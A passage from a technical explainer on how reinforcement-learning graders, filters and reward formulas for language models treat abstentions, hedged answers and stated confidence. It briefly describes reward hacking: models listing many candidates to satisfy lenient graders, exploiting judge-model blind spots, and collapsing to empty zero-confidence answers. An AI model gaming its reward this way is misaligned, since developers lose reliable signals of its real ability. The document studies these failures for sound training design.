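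The effect depends on how often the model already abstains. If it abstained half the time and its attempts were equally accurate, about 32% of the attempted answers in the remaining groups would be right, and the updates would still favour abstaining. The filter therefore limits how far abstention can grow on a hard problem. A developer worried about a model that abstains on everything might welcome this limit, but it is a side effect of a rule designed for binary rewards.

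### What training code compares

Training libraries differ on whether the filter counts correct answers or compares rewards. The example configuration in verl compares accuracy and drops any group whose rollouts are all correct or all incorrect. The *DAPO* guide for PSRL, another library, also uses accuracy by default. RLinf's *Decoupled Clip and Dynamic sAmpling Policy Optimization (DAPO)* describes the rule as requiring both correct and incorrect answers in each group. With these settings, the filter drops the group of five wrong answers and three abstentions before the update.

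In verl, a developer can filter on a reward-based metric instead of accuracy. One reason not to do this by default is that *DAPO* adds a penalty for overlong replies to the reward, so a group of eight wrong answers can have different rewards just because some are too long. A filter on the total reward would keep that group, and the update would only teach the model to give shorter wrong answers.

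Two other libraries can filter groups by the standard deviation of their rewards. AgentScope includes such a filter in its *trinity.buffer.operators.filters.reward_filter module*. NVIDIA's *An in-depth Walkthrough of DAPO in NeMo RL* describes one that keeps every group with a standard deviation above zero, which should include groups that mix wrong answers and abstentions. However, NVIDIA's example configuration clamps each reward to between 0 and 1 before rescaling it, so a penalty of −1 becomes 0, the same as an abstention. Keeping the two distinct requires lowering the bottom of the range to −λ.

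With OpenRLHF, the outcome depends on the developer's reward function, which returns rewards for computing advantages and separate scores, typically from 0 to 1, for filtering. If the scores record only whether an answer is correct, the filter can discard a group whose rewards would have favoured abstention.

These filters can also make it impractical to add many hard problems. In the example configurations of both verl and NVIDIA, the program samples for at most ten rounds to fill a batch, then stops with an error if the batch still isn't full. In verl, the error message includes advice to check the data. If a developer adds problems the model can't solve in order to teach abstention, but leaves a correctness filter on, the run may therefore stop.

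### Relabelling instead of removing

Wei and colleagues kept never-solved questions instead of removing them. They sampled 256 replies to each training question and, if none was correct, changed the reference answer to "I don't know". Sampling this many replies makes it less likely that they relabeled a question the model can sometimes answer. If the model answers a question correctly 1% of the time, it has an 8% chance of failing all 256 tries, compared with 85% for 16 tries.

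They used the new labels mainly in supervised training, as baselines for their reinforcement learning method. They trained one baseline to give the label directly and another on the model's own written reasoning, using a sample that ended in "I don't know" for each relabelled question. They also tested an optional version of the reinforcement learning that gave +1 for abstaining on a relabelled question and −1 for any other reply.

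Relabelling helped when the reward for the other questions was binary. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with access to retrieved documents, it reduced the share of wrong answers from 47.7% to 38.3%, averaged over four tests. With a three-way reward, that share barely changed (18.8% without relabelling, 18.9% with it), and the score for correct minus wrong answers fell from 25.6 to 23.2.

Wei and colleagues attribute this to outdated labels, which record which questions the model could answer before training. If the model later learns the answer to a relabelled question, giving that answer still earns −1. Relabelling also carries over errors in the dataset, since a question with a wrong reference answer gets the label "I don't know" even if the model could already answer it correctly.

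A plain three-way reward avoids stale labels because it scores the model's current attempts. While the model keeps failing a problem, its abstentions score better than its answers. Once it starts to succeed, correct answers score best. This works only if groups in which abstentions score best stay in the batch.

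## Writing the prompt and the grader: a reply must contain an answer to score

A problem that passes the filters still needs an instruction that tells the model where to put its final answer and a grader that checks that place. Developers write the two together. The grader can score a reply as correct only if it finds an answer there, and the usual instruction doesn't tell the model what to write if it has no answer.

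### One reply through the DAPO grader

The prompts in DAPO-Math-17K ask the model to work step by step and to end with a line of the form "Answer: $Answer", where $Answer stands for the answer to the problem. Suppose the problem is again to count the divisors of 360, and a reply ends with "Answer: 24". NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.dapo_math_verifier* (2025), a port of the grader that verl supplies for *DAPO*, processes the reply in four steps:

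1. It keeps only the last 300 characters. (A comment in the code notes that the longest answer in the MATH-500 test has 159.)
2. It searches for "Answer" followed by a colon and takes the rest of that line. If there are several such lines, it takes the last one. If there are none, it uses the text "[INVALID]" as the answer.
3. It normalises the answer. It drops everything up to the last equals sign, then removes spaces, dollar signs, LaTeX boxes and a list of words such as "degrees", "dollars" and "integers".
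4. It normalises the reference answer in the same way and checks whether the two strings are identical.

The port returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and NVIDIA's example configuration rescales these to the original's +1 and −1. RLinf's *GRPO training for Math Reasoning* uses +5 and −5. All three pairs of rewards give the same advantages under GRPO.

Normalisation lets the grader accept many correct answers written in different formats. The endings `d(360) = 24`, `$24$` and `\boxed{24}` all reduce to 24. But `24.` fails because no rule removes the full stop, and `24 divisors` fails because "divisors" is not on the list. If the model prints the label in bold, as `**Answer:** 24`, the two asterisks after the colon become part of the answer and the reply scores as wrong.

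An abstention goes through the same steps. "Answer: I don't know" becomes `Idon'tknow`, which does not equal 24. A refusal in ordinary prose usually has no answer line, so it becomes "[INVALID]". Both get the same score as a wrong number. The function also returns the extracted text, so a developer could tell the three cases apart, but the distinction does not affect the reward.

### Why developers keep extraction strict

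Comparing two short strings takes almost no computing, which matters when one batch contains 8,192 replies. It also always gives the same result for the same reply. *Reward Functions*, from the documentation of the small training framework retrain, describes the default grader as "Fast and deterministic". That grader compares the last boxed answer with the reference. Consistency is especially useful under GRPO, because if a grader gave 1 to one reply and 0 to another with the same answer, the difference would produce an update even though neither reply was better.

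Strict extraction is also harder to exploit. If a grader accepted the number 24 anywhere in a reply, a model could score by listing every integer up to 100. This kind of exploitation is called reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company DeepSeek avoided learned reward models when training its reasoning models on reasoning tasks because they are prone to reward hacking.

These reasons concern telling right answers from wrong ones. None of them requires an abstention to score the same as an error, and a program can recognise a fixed abstention phrase as easily as it recognises a number.

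### Partial credit for the right format

Under strict extraction, a model that solves a problem but writes the answer in the wrong place earns no reward. Some graders therefore add a small reward for following the format, so the model has something to learn from before it solves many problems.

verl's *Implement Reward Function for Dataset* describes such a grader for GSM8K. The model must put its final answer after four hash signs. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1, and a reply in the wrong format earns 0.

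The search pattern determines what counts as the right format. In the version of this code in Oumi, another training library, the default pattern accepts only digits, full stops, commas and a leading minus sign after the hash signs and a space. `#### 18` counts as an answer, but `#### I don't know` does not. The pattern also accepts `#### ...`, so with the format reward at 0.1, that reply earns more than `#### I don't know`.

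Oumi's code sets the format reward to 0 by default, whereas verl's documentation gives 0.1. XTuner's GSM8K grader uses the same digits-only pattern and also defaults to 0. Declining to answer earns the same reward as a wrong number when the format reward is 0, and less when it is 0.1.

Oumi's code also has a "flexible" mode, which takes the last number anywhere in the reply and misreads abstentions in a different way. If a model declines with "The problem doesn't give the weight of the other 12 boxes", the grader extracts 12 as the answer, and the refusal gets full marks if the reference answer is also 12. A plain "I don't know." contains no number, but a quirk in the loop makes the function return the full stop as the answer, so the refusal gets the format reward.

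Other graders give partial credit for any text in the required answer format. PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.envs.llm.reward.math* gives 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for any other non-empty text inside answer tags, and 0 if the tags are missing or empty. It describes this scheme as the standard GRPO convention. "I don't know" therefore earns 0.1 inside the tags, the same as a wrong answer, and 0 outside them. One grader in NVIDIA's *nemo rl.environments.rewards* also gives the format a weight of 0.1. Its format check looks for a boxed answer, so a boxed "I don't know" should pass just as a boxed number would.

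DeepSeek's model instead earns its format reward by enclosing its reasoning between an opening and a closing tag. The total reward is the sum of the accuracy and format rewards, weighted equally. For mathematics, the accuracy reward is 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise, according to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the *Nature* version of the paper.

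### What five replies earn

The table compares the three graders on a solvable problem. The verl column uses the documented format reward of 0.1 and the digits-only pattern. The DeepSeek-R1 column assumes a format reward of 1 or 0, as in a similar check documented in Hugging Face's *Reward Functions*. The first four replies are short and close their reasoning tags where the format requires them. The last reaches the length limit while the model is still reasoning.

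| Reply | verl, GSM8K example | *DAPO* | *DeepSeek-R1* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answer | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong number in the right format | 0.1 | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know" in the answer field | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Refusal in plain prose | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Cut off at the length limit | 0 | −2 | 0 |

Declining to answer never scores higher than giving a wrong number. The two score the same under the rules of *DAPO* and *DeepSeek-R1*, and declining scores 0.1 points lower under verl's.

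The format reward is a tenth of the reward for a correct answer, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The earlier group of five wrong answers and three abstentions produces no update under a binary reward. With the format reward, each wrong answer gets an advantage of +0.77 and each abstention gets −1.29, the same values as under a three-way reward but with the signs reversed. In this group, a format reward of 0.001 would produce the same advantages as 0.1.

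The small reward therefore matters most on problems the model cannot solve, where it trains the model to replace "I don't know" with a number. A correctness filter would prevent this by discarding the group. Dr. GRPO, which skips the division, would shrink the advantages to about +0.04 and −0.06.

If one of the five wrong numbers were correct instead, the format reward would have a smaller effect but would still lower the advantage of abstaining. Without the format reward, the correct reply would get an advantage of 2.65 and the other seven would get −0.38 each. With it, the correct reply would get 2.62, each wrong number −0.24 and each abstention −0.56.

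### Penalties for running out of room

Developers limit the length of rollouts because long replies take a lot of compute to generate. If a reply reaches the limit before its answer line, the grader finds no answer and scores it as wrong. *DAPO* notes that this can punish sound reasoning just for being long, which adds noise to the reward.

The paper describes two remedies. The first, overlong filtering, leaves the tokens of cut-off replies out of the update. Adding it to plain GRPO raised the score on AIME 2024 from 30% to 36%. The second, soft overlong punishment, subtracts a length penalty from the reward. With a limit of 20,480 tokens, the penalty is zero up to 16,384 tokens and then rises steadily to 1 at the limit. A correct reply of 18,432 tokens gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and a cut-off reply gets −1 − 1 = −2. Adding this penalty to a system that already had filtering and one other change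 raised the score from 38% to 41%. But according to verl, most of the paper's experiments, including the best run, did not use filtering, because it overlaps with the penalty.

The length penalty can make an abstention score better than a reply that reaches the length limit, as the format reward does in the DeepSeek-R1 column. A model that has reached 16,000 tokens without a solution gets −1 if it stops and declines, and −2 if it continues to the limit and fails. The penalty therefore encourages the model to stop in time, but guessing still has a higher expected score than declining if the guess has any chance of being right.

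With filtering alone, a model can do worse by declining to answer than by hitting the length limit. A cut-off reply contributes nothing to the update, while "I don't know" scores −1 and gets a negative advantage in any group that contains a correct answer.

### When a judging model replaces the pattern search

Some answers are hard to compare by rule, so developers use a language model to judge them. A judge doesn't need the answer in a fixed place, and it can recognise abstentions in more wordings than a short list of patterns could catch. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests whether models decline questions they should not answer, counts plain statements such as "I don't know" as abstentions, along with expressions of uncertainty, explanations of why a question is unanswerable, and partial answers.

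Whether the judge scores abstentions separately depends on its instructions. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* gives an example of the prompt that told DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model, how to compare replies with reference answers. The prompt allows two verdicts: "correct" if the reply fully agrees with the reference in reasoning and conclusion, and "incorrect" if it contains major errors or completely misses the core of the question. An honest "I don't know" on a solvable problem fits neither description well, but it doesn't agree with the reference, so the judge would almost certainly mark it incorrect.

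After a first stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used this judge to help select examples for supervised fine-tuning. For each problem, it sampled several replies and kept only those that the judge or a rule marked correct, which produced about 600,000 reasoning examples. An abstention could enter the set only if it matched the reference answer, so the model also had few or no abstentions to imitate on reasoning problems.

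The same supplement contains another judging prompt, which asks which of two replies is more helpful. It tells the judge that asking for clarification of an ambiguous request is more helpful than answering based on assumptions. DeepSeek applied helpfulness rewards to general requests such as writing, editing and factual questions, not to mathematics. A model trained under both sets of rules can earn credit for asking about an ambiguous request to edit a letter, but not for asking about an ambiguous mathematics problem.

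A judge's output also needs a parser. The example code in Ding's *Reward Loop*, part of verl's documentation, prompts a model to evaluate a GSM8K solution, then converts the last paragraph of its reply to an integer. If the conversion fails, the score is 0. The judge could therefore return 1, 0 or −1 for a correct answer, an abstention or an error, respectively. But if a developer told it to give an abstention 0.5, the conversion would fail and the abstention would get 0. Even with the integer scores, if the judge formatted its verdict on an error badly, the error would get 0, the same as an abstention.

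Developers therefore don't need to replace the rules with a judge to reward abstention, and doing so isn't enough by itself. A judge with only two verdicts produces the same binary reward as a string comparison. Using a judge also brings back some of the cost and opportunities for reward hacking that led developers to use rules.

### A reserved string for abstention

The smallest fix is to keep the rule-based grader and instruct the model in the prompt to write a set phrase in the answer field if it does not know the answer. The grader checks for that phrase before it looks for a number.

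*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) uses this design on GSM8K. The prompt asks for a last line that contains either "ANSWER:" and a number, or "ANSWER: I don't know" if the model is not sure. A correct number earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong or unreadable answer earns −λ. Scoring unreadable replies as errors prevents a model from avoiding the penalty by rambling or leaving out its answer. But a sincere refusal in any other words also earns −λ, so the model has to learn the exact phrase.

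Prompts can state the option to abstain more or less strongly. The prompt in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tells the model to answer only if it is certain and otherwise to write "I Don't Know", in a box for mathematics and inside answer tags for multiple-choice medical questions. But the error penalty may make answering worthwhile at much lower confidence. With λ = 1, for example, a model that is right 60% of the time earns more reward by answering than by abstaining, so training favours disregarding the instruction.

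Small differences in the phrase matter if the grader requires an exact match. Song and colleagues looked for a boxed "I don't know." with a full stop, while Zhai and colleagues specified "I don't know" without one. The position of the check also matters, since NVIDIA's port removes spaces during normalisation and a check after that step has to look for `Idon'tknow`.

A developer who adds unanswerable problems must also make sure that the grader accepts the phrase as a reference answer. Graders differ here:

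- NVIDIA's port needs no change. It normalises the reference and the reply in the same way, so "Answer: I don't know" matches a reference of "I don't know" and earns 1.
- The strict GSM8K pattern can never match such a reference, because it extracts only numbers. With a format reward of 0.1, a made-up number earns the most that any reply can earn on the problem.
- In version 0.25.0 of its training library, Hugging Face compared answers as text if it could not parse them as mathematics. A later version of Hugging Face's *Reward Functions* instead skips any example whose reference answer it cannot parse. An unanswerable problem with the plain reference "I don't know" would then presumably contribute no accuracy reward, however the model replied.

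If the grader recognises "I don't know" but scores it 0, the same as an error, abstaining on solvable problems is still not worthwhile. The rewards in every group are unchanged, and so are the advantages. (In a grader like verl's, the recognised phrase could earn the format reward, so it would tie with a wrong answer instead of scoring below one.) Song and colleagues scored the phrase the same as an error on solvable problems, and abstention fell in all four models when trained only on those problems. Zhai and colleagues scored it below an error on such problems.

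## Scoring hedged answers: why stated doubt earns nothing

An unsure model can also hedge instead of giving a bare answer or saying "I don't know". It can add a remark outside the answer field, such as "I'm not sure about the last step", put several candidates inside the field, or state its confidence as a number. Ordinary graders ignore the remark and the number, and they usually mark the list of candidates wrong.

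Suppose a problem has an integer answer, and a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to 42, 0.3 to 43 and 0.1 to all other integers combined. If these probabilities are accurate, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, answering "42" earns 0.6 on average.

### Doubt outside the answer field

If the model adds "43 is also possible" to its working, the remark helps a reader, but the average reward stays at 0.6 because NVIDIA's port of the *DAPO* grader checks only the answer line and PyTorch's grader checks only the answer tags.

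A caveat in the wrong place can make a correct answer lose the reward. NVIDIA's port turns "Answer: 42 (not certain)" into `42(notcertain)`, which doesn't match 42. The port also reads only the last 300 characters of a response, so if a longer caveat follows the answer line, the grader finds no answer.

Training may discourage even harmless expressions of doubt. If the replies in a group that express doubt are wrong more often than the others, they tend to get negative advantages. A reply's advantage applies to all of its tokens, so the update makes the expressions of doubt less likely along with the wrong answers. This effect is stronger when the model's doubts predict its errors more accurately.

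### Several candidates inside it

"42 or 43" contains the right answer 90% of the time, but it earns 0 under a grader that accepts one value. NVIDIA's port reduces it to `42or43`. "42, 43" becomes `4243`, because the code removes commas from any answer that is otherwise all digits. One hedged form can still score, by accident, because the port drops everything before the last equals sign. It therefore grades "x = 43 or x = 42" as 42, which earns 0.6 on average.

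Libraries that parse mathematics do recognise lists, since some problems have several solutions. The answer to x² = 4 is both 2 and −2, and a reply that lists them isn't hedging. These libraries compare the whole list with the whole reference:

- Hugging Face's *Math-Verify* compares sets as wholes and element by element. According to Hugging Face's *Releases* page, version 0.4.0 added support for expressions joined by "and" or "or". A boxed "42 or 43" should therefore become a pair of numbers, which doesn't equal the single number 42.
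- *Math Grader*, a checker built on the algebra library SymPy, splits a bracketed list into its elements and rejects it if the reference has a different number of them. The elements must also be in the same order.
- The judging model xVerify follows a written rule, which *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) reproduces. If a reply contains several answers, the judge checks whether later ones correct earlier ones and grades the final one. If the final answer is unclear, the verdict is "Incorrect".

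A grader may also count only one of several answers. An early version of Math-Verify merged two boxed answers into one set even when the second corrected the first, and version 0.4.1 fixed this. The library now tries the last match first, so a model that boxes 42 and later boxes 43 as an alternative would probably earn 0.3 on average instead of 0.6. The multiple-choice example in NVIDIA's *Equivalence Match* keeps the first answer instead. Its search pattern reads "Answer: B or C" as B, so adding "or C" doesn't change the score.

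### The case for accepting one answer

If a grader accepted a list whenever one of its candidates was correct, the average reward would be the sum of the candidates' probabilities, so the model would score highest by listing as many candidates as it could fit.

Developers have seen this kind of exploitation and now design against it. Math-Verify rejects an inequality as the answer when the reference is an interval, because a model asked to solve an inequality could otherwise learn to copy the one in the question. NVIDIA recommends using the narrowest rule that still covers all valid answers. It also recommends testing with ambiguous replies and several answer markers. Replacing the rules with a judging model doesn't remove the problem. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* reports that judging models are more accurate on a fixed set of replies. During training, however, it reports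 that models find patterns the judging models wrongly accept, which inflates the reward.

Partial credit is harder to design than it looks. If the reward is divided by the number of candidates, "42 or 43" earns 0.45 on average. Under this rule, a list's average reward is the average of its candidates' probabilities, which can't exceed the probability of the best one, so hedging never beats giving the most likely answer alone. If any pair that contains the right answer earns a flat 0.75 instead, "42 or 43" averages 0.675 and beats "42". A pair beats the single answer under this second rule whenever the second candidate is more than a third as likely as the first.

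Another option is to fix the length of the list. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) asked the model for exactly K different answers and rewarded it for each correct one. With K = 2, the example earns 0.9, and the model can't raise this by adding a third candidate. On questions with some of the supporting text removed, a model trained to give lists averaged 0.27 correct answers per list, while a model trained to give one answer and then prompted for several averaged 0.23. On a medical diagnosis task, however, the list-trained model's first answer was right 42% of the time, compared with 50% for single answers from the model trained to give one. The method also doesn't let a model decline, since it must supply K answers even when it has no idea.

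### RLCR: a reward for accurate confidence

A numerical confidence is easier to score than a list, because a program can compare it with the result of the check. *Beyond Binary Rewards*, by Damani, Puri and colleagues at MIT, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, introduced a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what could be wrong with it, and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Let c be 1 if the grader accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

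R = c − (q − c)²

The squared gap is the Brier score, a standard measure of how good a probability forecast is. With q = 0.6, the answer 42 earns 0.84 when right and −0.36 when wrong, for an average of 0.36. With q = 1, it earns 1 when right and −1 when wrong, for an average of 0.20.

If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward works out to

p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when q = p, so the model gets the highest average score by reporting its true chance of being right. That average is then p², which grows with p, so the model also scores best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove both results. The table applies the formula to the example, for a grader that accepts one value.

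| Answer and confidence | Average binary reward | Average RLCR reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 42, confidence 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 42, confidence 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 43, confidence 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| "42 or 43", confidence 0.9 | 0 | −0.81 |
| "I don't know", confidence 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model can be perfectly calibrated by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. The correctness term prevents this because such an answer earns 0, less than any honest attempt with some chance of success. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier score alone, it soon gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero.

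The model's confidence predicts whether the grader will mark its answer correct, which isn't always the same as whether the answer is true. In one example, the RLCR model had to give the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas after every paragraph containing the answer had been removed. It answered "French" with a confidence of 0.4. The reference answer is "Lithuanian-born French", so an exact string comparison marks "French" wrong.

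### Accuracy and calibration

In the main experiments, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B using GRPO with 32 replies per problem, without dividing the advantages by the standard deviation. One training set had 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one of the two necessary paragraphs for a third of these questions, both for another third, and neither for the rest. The other set had 15,000 Big-Math problems with numerical answers.

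They compared RLCR with a binary reward on accuracy and on expected calibration error, which sorts answers into ten bins by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, so 0 is perfect. The model trained with a binary reward had never learned to report a confidence, so they asked it for one after it answered. Each cell lists the results for the original model, the binary reward and RLCR, in that order.

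| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 39.7% / 63.0% / 62.1% | 0.53 / 0.37 / 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 53.3% / 53.9% / 56.2% | 0.40 / 0.46 / 0.21 |
| Big-Math | Three mathematics datasets | 56.1% / 72.9% / 72.7% | 0.39 / 0.26 / 0.10 |
| Big-Math | Five other datasets | 47.8% / 52.5% / 50.9% | 0.45 / 0.49 / 0.25 |

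On tasks like those used in training, RLCR lowers accuracy by less than one point and removes most of the calibration error. On other tasks, training with the binary reward worsens calibration, while RLCR roughly halves the original model's calibration error.

The results vary by dataset. The 2.3-point accuracy gain on the six other datasets comes almost entirely from two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MATH-500. On CommonsenseQA, RLCR has a calibration error of 0.30. The model trained with the binary reward has an error of only 0.09, because it states a confidence close to 100% on nearly everything and happens to be right 91% of the time on that dataset. On SimpleQA, where both models get only about 12% right, RLCR's error is 0.34 and the binary model's is 0.88.

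Most of the improvement comes from the reward, and the written analysis adds a smaller part. Asking the binary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered its error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model without the analysis still had an error of 0.09, and its replies averaged 113 tokens instead of 249. OLMo-2-7B-Instruct also had a lower error on HotpotQA with RLCR, 0.09 compared with 0.38 with the binary reward. For Qwen3-8B the error fell less, from 0.36 to 0.23.

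A developer could instead train a second model to predict whether the first one's answers are right. On HotpotQA this gave an error of 0.07, close to RLCR's 0.03, but it means training and running two 7B models. On mathematics the second model was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring a random correct answer above a random wrong one 78% of the time, compared with 67% for RLCR. A version of RLCR that first learned from 500 written analyses also reached 78%, but its accuracy on other tasks fell to 43.8%. It often worked out the right answer and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding one sentence to the prompt brought the accuracy back up to 49.8%.

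### An honest guess still pays

RLCR rewards a model for admitting doubt about an answer, but not for withholding it. On a solvable problem, "I don't know" earns at most 0, while a guess with honestly stated confidence earns p² on average, where p is the probability that the guess is right. This is above zero whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

Declining scores higher on average than a badly overconfident guess. The average reward can also be written as q(2p − q), which is negative when the stated confidence, q, is more than twice the true chance of being right, p. A model that claims 50% confidence on problems it solves 10% of the time loses 0.15 on average, so it would do better to decline. It would do better still to answer with a stated confidence of 10%, as RLCR trains it to do.

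The models' replies fit this incentive. When asked who won an oceanography prize in 2018, the RLCR model gave a wrong name with 25% confidence and wrote in its analysis that the name was not well known in the field. The binary model gave a different wrong name with 100% confidence. The first reply is easier to distrust, but someone who reads only the answer field sees a made-up name in both cases.

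Another scoring rule, the logarithmic score, can reward abstaining. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states that confidence, it scores p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p) on average, which is negative when p is below about 0.65. A model less sure than that does better by giving an invalid answer with zero confidence, which scores zero. Damani and colleagues tested this on a task of predicting the next of five outcomes from at most five earlier draws, where the model could enter −1 to abstain. With the logarithmic score, it abstained on nearly every problem. With the Brier score, it kept answering and was right 34.4% of the time. Abstaining may have been the best policy under the logarithmic score, although they treat it as a failure. If all sets of probabilities are equally likely beforehand, even five identical draws make the same outcome only 60% likely next time,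 which is below the 0.65 threshold. On HotpotQA, the model trained with the logarithmic score didn't fall into abstaining, and its accuracy was 59.5%.

A developer who wants abstention from a model trained with RLCR has to add a confidence cut-off after training and replace any answer below it with "I don't know." If errors carry a penalty of λ, the right cut-off for a calibrated model is λ/(1 + λ). The answer 42, with confidence 0.6, would pass with λ = 1, where the cut-off is 0.5, but not with λ = 4, where it is 0.8. The same trained model works with either penalty, whereas a three-way reward fixes the penalty during training.

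How well the cut-off works depends on the quality of the stated confidences. On held-out HotpotQA questions with paragraphs removed, the RLCR model gave a correct answer higher confidence than a wrong one 80% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.08, so a cut-off could withhold many of the errors. On SimpleQA, it ranked the correct answer higher only 60% of the time, and its stated confidences were far from its 12% accuracy, so a cut-off chosen by the formula would probably let through many wrong answers.

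Damani and colleagues also trained a model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.31, ten times RLCR's. But they measured calibration with a prompt that forbade abstaining, so the comparison doesn't test whether RLCR with a cut-off declines the right questions more often than a model that learned to decline during training.

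## Comparing replies within a group: no signal when every attempt fails

GRPO compares the replies to one problem with each other, so the effect of an abstention depends on the model's other replies. Under a binary reward, this comparison can discourage an abstention but never reinforce it.

### Two groups of eight

Suppose a model replies eight times to a problem that is too hard for it. Six replies are wrong answers and two are "I don't know". Under a binary reward, all eight replies score 0, so every advantage is zero. This is an all-wrong group, meaning a group with no correct reply, even if some or all of the replies are abstentions.

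(The standard deviation is zero too, so the formula reads 0/0. Training code avoids this by adding a small constant to the denominator or by setting the advantages to zero.)

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proves that the rewards contribute nothing to the update from a group in which every attempt fails, but notes that other terms of the training objective may still change the model. One common term is a KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting from its starting version. Here it would pull the model back towards its original rate of abstention, but it does not reward abstaining.

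Now suppose one of the six answers is correct. As in any group of eight with one correct reply, the correct answer gets an advantage of +2.65, and the five wrong answers and two abstentions get −0.38 each.

In general, if k of G replies are correct, the advantages are

- correct answer: +√((G − k)/k)
- any other reply: −√(k/(G − k))

These formulas follow from the exact treatment of finite groups in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026). *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that only the counts matter. The formulas don't include a reply's content or the model's confidence, so an honest "I don't know" gets the same advantage as a confident error. The second expression is zero when k is zero and negative otherwise, so an abstention's advantage is never positive.

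| Correct replies out of 8 | Correct answer, GRPO | Abstention, GRPO | Abstention, Dr. GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.125 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.25 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | −0.875 |

The penalty for abstaining is largest on problems the model nearly always solves, where abstaining is a poor choice. It is small on hard problems, but even there abstaining is never rewarded.

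### Why abstention fades when wrong answers lose as much

Wrong answers and abstentions get the same negative advantage, but training does not reduce them equally, because rewarding a correct answer also makes the model more likely to answer at all. In the second group, the advantages of the six answers add up to 2.65 − 5 × 0.38 ≈ +0.76, and those of the two abstentions add up to −0.76. The update therefore favours answering over abstaining, even though five of the six answers were wrong.

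In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov derive a formula for the average size of this effect. It applies to advantages that subtract the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation, as in Dr. GRPO. Let h be the probability that the model answers a given problem, so that it abstains with probability 1 − h. The expected push towards answering is

(G − 1) · h(1 − h) · (average reward for answering − average reward for abstaining)

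The push on the log-odds of answering, log(h/(1 − h)), is the total advantage of the replies that answer, where h is the probability of answering. Under a 1/0 reward, the average reward for answering exceeds that for abstaining by p, the probability that an answer is right. For a group of G replies, the push is therefore (G − 1)h(1 − h)p.

We can check this case by counting. If a group has k correct answers and a abstentions, each abstention has an advantage of −k/G, so the group pushes towards answering by ak/G. In the second group above, this is 2 × 1/8 = 0.25. The product ak is the number of pairs of an abstention and a correct answer. There are G(G − 1) ordered pairs of replies, and the probability that the first abstains and the second is correct is (1 − h)hp. The average of ak is therefore G(G − 1)(1 − h)hp, and dividing by G gives the formula.

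Training pushes the model towards answering if it sometimes solves the problem (p > 0) and doesn't push it either way if it never does (p = 0), so no value of p favours abstaining. With groups of eight replies and a model that answers half the time, the push towards answering is 0.875 at p = 0.5, about 0.09 at p = 0.05, and zero at p = 0.

The push is scaled by h(1 − h), which is largest when the model answers half the time. At p = 0.5, the push falls from 0.875 at that point to 0.035 when the model answers 99% of the time, because few groups then contain an abstention to compare with. The last abstentions may therefore take a long time to disappear, but nothing in the reward makes abstention more likely.

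Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, changes the size of each group's push but not its direction. (With an error penalty, it can also shift the confidence threshold.)

### How updates carry over to other problems

If the model treated every problem separately, abstention would persist on the problems it never solves, since their groups give no signal against it. But all problems share the same parameters. *Honesty Is a Race* assumes that an update on one problem shifts the choice on another in proportion to how well their gradients align, where a gradient is the direction in which changing the parameters most increases the log-odds of answering. It also replaces the alignment of each pair with an average over similar pairs, which it assumes is positive. Under these assumptions, training on solvable problems makes the model more likely to answer every problem, and the unsolvable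 ones do nothing to counter this.

The paper's experiments on code support this assumption. A model had to judge whether a short Python function was correct or buggy, and to support a verdict of "buggy" with an input that makes the function fail. For two models, an update on correct programs moved the verdict on buggy ones 0.89 and 0.99 times as far as an update on other buggy programs did. In another run, one of the models trained only on buggy programs, and the share of correct programs it judged correct fell from 80% before training to zero after 30 steps.

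These models stated their verdict at the start of a reply, before giving any evidence. A reasoning model usually decides whether to abstain after pages of working. That working may show that the model is stuck, which may make it easier to treat hard problems differently.

Song and colleagues' results suggest that updates carry over only partly between solvable and unanswerable problems. Training on solvable problems alone reduced abstention on unanswerable ones, as the assumption predicts. But when 10% of the training problems were unanswerable, three of the four models declined most of the unanswerable test questions. If every update had carried over fully, the models could not have learned to treat the two kinds of problem differently. With each problem weighted equally, they would have moved towards answering everything as long as more than a ninth of their answers to solvable problems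 were correct. The comparison is loose because Song and colleagues did not use GRPO.

### How common all-wrong groups are

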